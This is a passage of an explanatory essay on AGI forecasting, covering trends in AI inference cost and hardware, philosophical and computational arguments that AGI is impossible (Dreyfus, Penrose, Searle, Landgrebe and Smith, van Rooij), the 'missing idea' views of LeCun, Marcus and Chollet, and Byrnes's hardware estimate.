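| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
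|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| Competition mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The software result rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. The rate also varied greatly with performance. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

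Cheaper chips explain a small part of this. For models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, the cost on the science test fell 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues divide this by 1.43 to account for the falling price of hardware and attribute the remaining factor, about 3.2, to better methods. The title of the hardware study they cite gives an improvement in performance per dollar of around 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave a factor of 3.5. Either way, a fixed ability would keep getting cheaper for some time after chips stopped improving.

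Dettmers and his colleagues had an existing model, GLM 4.5-Air, produce 7,000 examples of programming work on one codebase, which took the equivalent of 19 days on one graphics processor. A smaller model trained on these examples matched GLM 4.5-Air on that codebase. They could copy the ability cheaply only because somebody had already paid to train the larger model.

The cost of running the best model available, meanwhile, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends can hold because

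cost of a result = price of each unit of work × units of work needed.

In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of each unit of work falls tenfold, but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much work. The new best result then costs ten times as much as the previous best did, although getting the previous result now costs a tenth as much as before. The estimate of rising costs is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

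On the science questions, about half of the progress among the best-value models was associated with higher spending. Their scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 with cost held constant. Spending mattered much less in mathematics and software.

### A slower fall in list prices

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He linked 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. The 95% interval for the annual decline is about 10% to 59%.

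This came almost entirely from new models that did more for a similar price. Price cuts on existing models averaged only about 7% a year. If a company sells one model for $10 and then releases a much better one for $10, no list price has changed, but the old level of performance should now cost less than $10.

Gundlach and colleagues track the best deals, which matter most to a buyer who is free to switch, while Zhu estimates the price of capability across the whole market. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all, but his counts of the tokens used per task come from a single measurement in mid-2026, so they are a poor guide to earlier months.

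His index also did not fall between January and July 2026. This is only weak evidence that hardware has stopped getting cheaper, because the interval for those months includes both a fall of 17% and a rise of 32%, and list prices leave out discounts. Sellers also have little reason to cut prices while demand for chips exceeds supply.

Which rate continues will matter a great deal if the first AGI is expensive to run. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At Zhu's rate, the same work would still cost about $6 million after ten years.

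## Arguments that no computer can be generally intelligent

The price of chips affects when AGI arrives only if a computer could be generally intelligent. Some people think no computer could be, but they disagree about why.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts such arguments by the obstacle they claim. Some claim that human-level language is uncomputable, so no program could produce it in any amount of time. Others claim that a program could exist but would take impossibly long to run, or that a fast program could exist but no machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Still others claim that human language isn't a computational process at all. The differences matter for hardware because enough of it, however expensive, could in principle run a very slow program, but no amount could solve an uncomputable problem. Guerzhoy found that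 surprisingly many of the arguments come down to claims about learning.

### Dreyfus on skill and context

Hubert Dreyfus expanded his 1965 report into a book in 1972. He objected to the assumption, common in AI at the time, that a mind works by applying rules to a store of facts. His argument has three premises:

1. Everyday intelligence depends on skill and on a sense of what matters in a situation.
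2. Nobody can fully state this skill and this sense as facts and rules.
3. A program has only the facts and rules that programmers state.

Therefore no program can be generally intelligent.

Learning to drive illustrates the first two premises. An instructor may tell a beginner to change gear at 20 miles an hour. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, and does it differently on a hill or behind a cyclist. If a programmer adds a rule for hills, the program needs another rule to recognise when a slope counts as a hill, and that rule needs further rules. Dreyfus thought that adding rules could never end this regress, and that people end it with a practised sense of the situation.

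Context causes a similar difficulty. If a program stores a million facts and must decide which ones bear on a customer's complaint, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs to consider, and 2 to the power of a million combinations of any size. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later made this "frame problem" his main argument against computer models of the mind. Guerzhoy notes that the general problem is computationally intractable, but that Fodor did not claim people always solve it exactly. A machine that usually picks the relevant facts, as people do, might need far less computation.

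The best reply to Dreyfus is that his third premise is false of programs that learn. A neural network that learns to steer from recordings of human drivers contains no hand-written rule about hills. It follows exact rules of arithmetic, but Dreyfus objected to rules about the world, such as when to change gear. His argument therefore applies to programs built from hand-written facts and rules, including the expert systems of the 1980s, but not to neural networks.

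Dreyfus largely accepted this. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote that neural networks avoided his original objection. But they doubted that a network would generalise from examples as people do unless it resembled the brain in size and structure, and perhaps also had a humanlike body and human needs. Experiments can test this doubt, and the doubt itself does not show that a computer must generalise worse than a person.

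### The Gödel argument of Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, so a computer can list everything that follows from it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".

Suppose F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. So F does not prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

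The philosopher John Lucas used this result against the idea of a mechanical mind in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument from 1989 onwards:

1. Whatever mathematics a computer can prove, some formal system F can prove too.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.

Therefore no computer can match the human mathematician.

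The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning establishes that G is true if F is consistent, and a computer can prove this too. To assert G itself, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G, which would make G false. Lucas's argument requires the mathematician to know this even when F matches all of the mathematician's own reasoning, but nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege built a foundation for arithmetic on principles he considered secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

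Penrose replied that the argument needs only methods of proof that mathematicians consider beyond doubt. But a mathematician may trust each method without recognising the enormous list of rules that would describe them all. She then can't tell that the system is consistent or work out its sentence G. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if a person is a machine, they cannot know which machine they are.

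The first premise also restricts computers less than it seems to. A computer follows exact rules, but the sentences it prints don't have to be consistent with each other. A program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them is not limited to the theorems of a consistent system. *Learning in brain and machine* draws a narrower conclusion from Lucas and Penrose, that the mind is not a system of formal logic. This would count against attempts to build a mind out of logical statements, but not against every program.

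Even if the argument were sound, it would have little bearing on the pace of AI. A machine that failed to recognise one peculiar sentence for each formal system could still design bridges, argue cases in court and prove most theorems that interest mathematicians. Penrose also leaves room for artificial minds of another kind. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose thinks human thought may be computation in some sense, but not the kind that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, can carry out. If Penrose is right, engineers who wanted to build such a mind would need a device that uses the same unknown physics as the brain.

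### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's argument of 1980 starts from a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to pass back, purely by their shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would understand none either. He later set out the reasoning in steps:

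1. A program handles symbols only by their form.
2. A mind understands what symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to understand what they mean.

Therefore running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system. The man, the rulebook and his notes might together understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program could amount to a second mind, which the man might not notice.

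Intuition is a poor guide to what a computer would understand, partly because computation on the brain's scale is hard to imagine. At one operation a second, a person would need about 30 million years to do the 10¹⁵ operations that Carlsmith thinks are probably enough to match one second of the brain's work.

Forecasting AI doesn't require settling this dispute. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do and gives no reason to expect a delay.

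Landgrebe and Smith (2019) wrote in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that they go "one step further" than Searle, because they deny that any computer could converse like a person. Their argument, unlike Searle's, implies a limit on performance.

### Landgrebe and Smith on models that nobody can build

Jobst Landgrebe, who has worked for an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in 2019 that a computer needs a mathematical model of any task it is meant to do. They claimed that no such model of human dialogue is possible. Since they considered dialogue a necessary part of general intelligence, they concluded that AGI is impossible.

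They gave three reasons why a machine could not learn dialogue from examples: dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data, and the words leave out much of what the speakers mean. One of the mathematical conditions they had in mind was the Markov property, which holds when the next step in a process depends only on the present state. Dialogue lacks this property if the state is only the last remark. But a program can treat the whole conversation so far as the present state, and language models do this for very long conversations.

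Their case has since become more general. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their book, first published in 2022, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
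3. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model that captures the whole behaviour of such a system.

Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on each other, energy flows through it, its behaviour depends on context, and even the set of states it can be in changes over time. They emphasise that their claim is about the availability of models, not about speed or hardware. A computer a billion times faster would make no difference if nobody could write or train the program it should run.

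They accept that partial models of complex systems work for limited purposes. For example, they count heated water as non-ergodic, yet engineers can predict its behaviour well enough to design boilers. They argue that intelligence needs the whole system because intoxication and other partial disturbances damage a person's thinking. Such damage shows that a brain depends on its own parts, but a machine built differently could depend on different ones.

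### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The mathematical core of their argument is that complex systems lack a property called *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average of one case over a long time equals the average over all possible cases at one moment. If X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t, this means

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where E[X] is the average over all possible cases. The formal definition is that the possible histories cannot be split into groups that each have a chance strictly between 0 and 1 and that the process never moves between. A process is *non-ergodic* if the long-run average doesn't settle down, or if it settles on something other than E[X] in more than a negligible share of cases.

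Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a player gets about as many wins as losses, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth per round is therefore

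√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

which is a loss of about 5%.

Two rounds are enough to show how both can be true. A player who starts with $100 is equally likely to win twice, win then lose, lose then win, or lose twice.

| Result | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| Win, win | $225 |
| Win, lose | $90 |
| Lose, win | $90 |
| Lose, lose | $36 |
| Average | $110.25 |

Three of the four results leave the player poorer, but the average rises because the lucky player gains so much. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with, so the average alone is a very bad basis for advising individual players.

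### From changing distributions to failed learning

Landgrebe and Smith then apply this to machine learning. A program trains on n examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and the right answer yᵢ. If f is the program's rule for giving answers, and ℓ is a penalty that is larger for worse answers, the average penalty in training is

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ... + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The user cares about the expected penalty on future cases. The training average estimates this well only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case is as common among future cases as it is among the examples.

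Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot learn to be generally intelligent because no training sample is representative of the situations that human intelligence handles. People and their surroundings keep producing new situations, so a low penalty in training does not guarantee good performance later.

A spam filter shows what a changed distribution does. Suppose that the filter makes mistakes on 1% of messages like those it trained on. A new kind of spam then makes up 20% of the mail, and the filter misses half of it. The share of messages it gets wrong becomes

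0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

The filter is now much worse, but it still works, and its makers can train it on the new spam. How badly learning fails depends on how much the world changes and how quickly the program can adapt. Landgrebe and Smith's formula does not show that the loss is always too large, which they would have to show to get from "no guarantee" to "impossible".

A process can also be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Across all the coins, half of the tosses are heads, but any single coin gives only heads or only tails. The process is therefore non-ergodic, even though the contents of the bag never change. A program that has learned what is in the bag can predict every later toss of a new coin after seeing just one.

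Peters's gamble is just as easy to learn. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and their chances, then calculate that most players lose. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they say have no recurring patterns of this kind. But their argument then depends on the claim that human life lacks patterns a machine could learn, which does not follow from non-ergodicity.

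### Whether physics guarantees a simulated brain

The most ambitious objection to Landgrebe and Smith uses the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, such a computer could simulate it.

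Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They also say that a simulation needs the brain's governing equations and its exact starting state, which nobody can measure because it involves roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constant exchanges with the surroundings. Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment.

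The point about measurement is a strong argument against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle. It also narrows their thesis considerably. They say they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. So they claim that nobody will ever find the right program, not that no such program could exist.

Their last answer sets too high a standard. A person is also a single history of a non-ergodic system and cannot predict an open environment either. A simulated brain would have general intelligence if it coped with the world as well as the original did.

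A related objection uses theorems from around 1990, which show that a large enough neural network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorems assume a fixed function and don't show that training will find the right network. But the theorems do rule out one reason for pessimism, that networks are too simple to represent intelligent behaviour.

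### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith assume that a generally intelligent machine would have to model the brain, but a machine might do the same work in another way. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess, without a model of his brain.

Some researchers say that general intelligence does not require an accurate simulation of human intelligence, and they define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that this definition would make a worm intelligent, since a nematode with 302 neurons can reproduce in a compost heap. The example shows that the definition is too broad. A definition based on the mental work that people do excludes the worm and still leaves open how a machine should do that work.

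In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter defined a general learner that contains no model of a brain. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. The main assumption is that the environment follows some probability distribution that a computer could calculate, though the learner does not have to know which one.

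This ideal learner is uncomputable, so Hutter also described a limited version. In each cycle it runs every program up to a length of l bits for t steps and selects the best output. There are about 2ˡ such programs, so a cycle takes roughly

t × 2ˡ steps.

For programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. No conceivable fall in the price of computing would make a computation of that size practical. Hutter's work therefore shows that general intelligence can be defined without reference to the brain, but it does not show that anyone can build a machine that meets the definition.

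Hutter's limited version also assumes that some program of that length behaves intelligently enough, an assumption he calls "the very basis of AI". Landgrebe and Smith reject this assumption, or at least deny that anyone could find the program. They disagree with Hutter about whether the world has enough structure for a program to find.

### How brains cope

This is a difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith, because brains operate in the same changing world as machines. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

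Brains also rely on past experience. Evolution shaped them over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then spends about two decades learning. If past experience could not prepare a learner for new situations, brains could not handle them either. But if it prepares brains because gravity, grammar and other people's motives stay much the same while individual situations change, a machine could use the same regularities.

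People cope less well with new situations than the phrase "general intelligence" suggests. Someone who moves to a country with an unfamiliar language needs years to speak it well, and experienced bankers lose fortunes in crises unlike any they have seen. People are generally intelligent despite many such failures, so a machine does not have to avoid them to be generally intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists, so they cannot explain the difference by giving the brain a non-physical ability. They could say that the brain is a physical process that works even though nobody can write down its equations. That may be true, but evolution produced the brain by trial and error, without equations, and training a neural network is also a search that needs no prior description of the result. They reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model, only a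 very large one, and that no such search will capture the whole of a complex system. They add that much practical skill works below consciousness and leaves no record for a machine to train on. This would limit learning from text, but a robot could record its own attempts.

Their argument gives good reasons to expect machines to fail when conditions change, and it can explain particular failures, but it does not show that machines must always fail where people succeed.

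### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues for a limit on machine learning that would apply even with perfect data. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method, even one not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. The question is whether she can find it in a reasonable time.

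They describe each situation s as a string of n bits. B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of producing human-like behaviour by chance, and ε(n) is a small improvement over chance. This improvement can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, suppose each situation has two possible behaviours, only one is human-like, and ε(n) is 1/n². With 100-bit situations, the program has to be right only 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

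Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this task is *intractable*, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. An example of such growth is 2ⁿ. If n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. The solver is promised that one of two cases holds and must say which. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that length predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.

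Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method of learning. Someone could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Give her method the examples from the puzzle as if they were situations and human behaviours.
2. Test the program that it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

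If a perfect program exists, her method will almost certainly find one that beats chance in one of the attempts. If no program can beat chance, neither can any that her method finds. Her fast method would therefore solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so the method cannot exist. The result depends on unproven assumptions about computation that most computer scientists believe, such as P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

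If the theorem applied to human behaviour, AGI would be possible in principle, but building it by learning would take too much compute. If the number of steps doubled with each bit added to the description of a situation, doubling the available compute would allow descriptions only one bit longer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, which would add three or four bits annually. At that rate, adding 1,000 bits would take nearly 300 years, and even an enormous fall in chip prices would hardly matter.

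Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their theorem that present AI systems are "decoys" that fail to match human behaviour even approximately, and that engineers are astronomically unlikely to build anything like a human mind in the next few decades. They also reject building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly learn each part and quickly combine the parts, they would have a fast way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

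### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof allows the examples to come from any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary distribution may lack. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people write mostly follows the grammar of a language. A method could learn from data with this structure and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

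He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the collection used in the 2012 image competition. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained a network that labelled them well. By the same reasoning, learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would also be intractable.

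The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known for decades that some such patterns are unlearnable. For example, if somebody labels each message with a bit from a good secret code, the labels are easy to produce with the key but hard to learn to predict without it. The theorem would limit AGI only if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst of these patterns.

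Guerzhoy compares this with the standard logic problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can be true together. The problem is intractable in general but easy if each condition involves at most two variables. Proving that a particular list is hard requires examining that list.

In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's, because she has perfect data and a very low target, so the real task must be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder in one way, by requiring her method to work for every distribution. He reports that van Rooij emphasizes, both in the paper and in a social-media post, the restriction to distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. But this restriction still allows coded messages and strings that no person would write.

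Another possible defence is that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in the proof. Guerzhoy doubts that this defence works. Because human memory is limited, people usually write down the intermediate steps of a long procedure. The procedure may be much easier to learn if the training data include those steps. Without them, the task can become unnatural, like predicting a coded message without the key. The training data may also already include a program for the procedure that people are following.

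A successful proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The image network of 2012 learned well partly because its design suited the structure of photographs. A design that suits human behaviour equally well may or may not exist. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, and does not claim to have proved that it is tractable. *Computational Brain & Behavior* published both their paper and, in 2026, his objection.

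In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If people are physical organisms, a physical process on Earth has already produced general intelligence. Anyone who thinks that no physical process can produce it efficiently must believe either that P equals NP or that an extraordinarily unlikely event happened. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt the standard assumption that P does not equal NP than to believe in such an event.

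This choice is less forced than he suggests. Intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and evolution produced brains of one particular size. An intractable problem can still be feasible to solve at that size. But the same point weakens the theorem as a forecast, because even if human behaviour were intractable to learn in general, the proof doesn't establish how much compute is needed to learn it at the level of complexity that people handle.

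## The view that AI lacks an idea, not hardware

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever find a program with general intelligence. People who hold the missing-idea view expect somebody to find one, but not by applying more compute to present methods. They accept that compute improves the abilities AI systems already have. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet are the best-known proponents, and each emphasises a different missing ability.

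### LeCun on models of the physical world

LeCun helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. He left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). A world model predicts how a system's surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. He said in a Paris lecture in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

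LeCun supports this with a calculation reported in a Chinese news article, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, receiving about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves.

Text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

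Sight: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has seen about as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The comparison between what a child sees and what text contains is weaker than it looks. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn. People born blind are also generally intelligent, although they learn about the physical world through touch and movement. And developers can train current kinds of network on video, so a shortage of information in text doesn't show that the methods are wrong.

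LeCun's answer to the last point is a different way of learning from video, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). A program that must predict every pixel of the next frame spends effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA converts both frames into shorter summaries and predicts only the second summary. If E is the part that summarises, x the present frame, a the action taken, y the next frame and P the predictor, training reduces

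‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted summary and the actual one. To plan, the system tries out actions in P and picks one whose predicted result is close to the summary of its goal. Training needs a safeguard, because a program that gave every frame the same summary would predict perfectly and learn nothing.

In 2025 Meta trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple grasping and moving tasks for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen. This suggests the method works, but not that general intelligence requires it.

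### Marcus on reliable reasoning

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but don't reliably apply a rule outside them. In an early experiment he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. A person who sees 0010 copied as 0010 and 1010 as 1010 will copy 1111 correctly, but the network tended to output 1110. Each of its output units learned separately, and the unit for the last digit was trained only on examples where the correct output was 0.

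He proposes combining neural networks with *symbolic* programs, which apply explicit rules to variables, so that a rule like "copy the digit" works for any digit. Case and Danger give some support for such hybrids in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built a purely symbolic program for one of Chollet's puzzle tests, and combining it with a neural network scored higher than either did alone.

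In June 2025 Marcus pointed to an experiment in which Apple researchers tested AI models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, solved it with a few discs but mostly failed with around eight or more. A textbook program solves it for any number of discs. Marcus took this as evidence that the models had not really mastered the rule for solving the puzzle.

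There is another possible explanation. With n discs the solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a system that knows the rule and gets each move right 99.9% of the time succeeds with probability

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1).

This gives 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. Small slips can therefore add up to a sharp collapse, and better training may reduce those slips without any new idea. Language models can also write and run a short program that solves the puzzle. Marcus sees that as a success for his own proposal, because the program is symbolic. If he is right, developers have already begun to adopt the missing idea, as a tool that the model calls.

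### Chollet on learning new skills

Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", according to *ARC-AGI Series* by ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run his tests. By this definition, a program that plays a game well after ten million practice games may be less intelligent than a person who plays it passably after three. Developers can train a system in almost any single skill with enough examples, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. His tests use puzzles with new rules and give only a few examples of each.

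Chollet agrees that falling computing costs largely drove the breakthroughs of the 2010s, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. But he thinks the success of ever-larger models then led people to confuse memorised skill with intelligence. As he put it in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

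Chollet also thinks developers found part of the missing idea in 2024, when they turned to what he calls test-time adaptation. According to The Decoder, a model that uses it changes its approach, or even itself, while working on a new problem. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build systems that invent solutions as flexibly as human programmers do.

Chollet has blamed slow progress on too much belief in one method, the opposite of the low-expectations explanation. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls Chollet's 2024 claim that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that language models had drawn attention away from other research and that laboratories had stopped publishing their best work. Nobody can measure how fast the alternatives would have advanced, and the language-model boom also paid for chips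 that other methods can use.

### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who had worked on it since the summer of 2024 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). AAAI (2025) also surveyed the wider field, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

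Besides large language models, "current AI approaches" could include image systems, robots that learn by trial and error and the reasoning models that were then new. Two respondents who gave the same answer may therefore have had different methods in mind. The news coverage interpreted the result more narrowly. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as a judgement on large language models, and Fortune (2025) offered it as support for LeCun.

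The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Another 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. University researchers rarely get to train the largest models, and people who work for companies have a financial interest in being optimistic.

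The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Participants chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, 76% would be about 112 people out of 147.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to organise the report, gave Live Science a technical reason for doubt. Present methods train large *feedforward circuits*, in which data passes through a fixed number of stages. Russell thinks such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. In Go, for example, a connected group of stones can have any length and shape. A short program can follow the group from stone to stone, but a circuit must do this in a limited number of stages. He thinks this is why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. Reasoning models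 partly avoid the limit because they run the circuit again for each piece of text and can build on what they have already written.

Some respondents thought progress had stalled and noted that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released it that August.

### Why a missing idea has no date

Respondents to the AAAI survey could answer this item without predicting when AGI would come. Someone who expected the necessary idea within two years and someone who expected it in a century could both answer "very unlikely".

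A simple model shows how much is left open. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of finding the idea in any given year. The chance that they have found it after t years is

1 − 0.95ᵗ,

which reaches one half after about 13.5 years. If they fail for ten years, the median wait from then on is still 13.5 years, so a long failure brings the date no closer.

The wait also depends on how many ideas are missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each needs its own idea and has a 5% chance of being solved each year, the median date for solving all six is about 43 years away. If one idea solves several of them, the wait is much shorter. We can't tell from the list how many ideas are needed. The paper also claims that language models have made no progress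 on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that they can now complete much longer tasks than before.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

If AI lacks an idea, the hardware may already be good enough. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, estimated in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* how much hardware a finished AGI would need. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

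These figures are for running the system, not training it. They also assume people have had three years since the method became widely known to make it efficient.

Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons, but chose lower values. He took 10¹⁴ synapses, at most one signal a second through each, and one FLOP per signal:

10¹⁴ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

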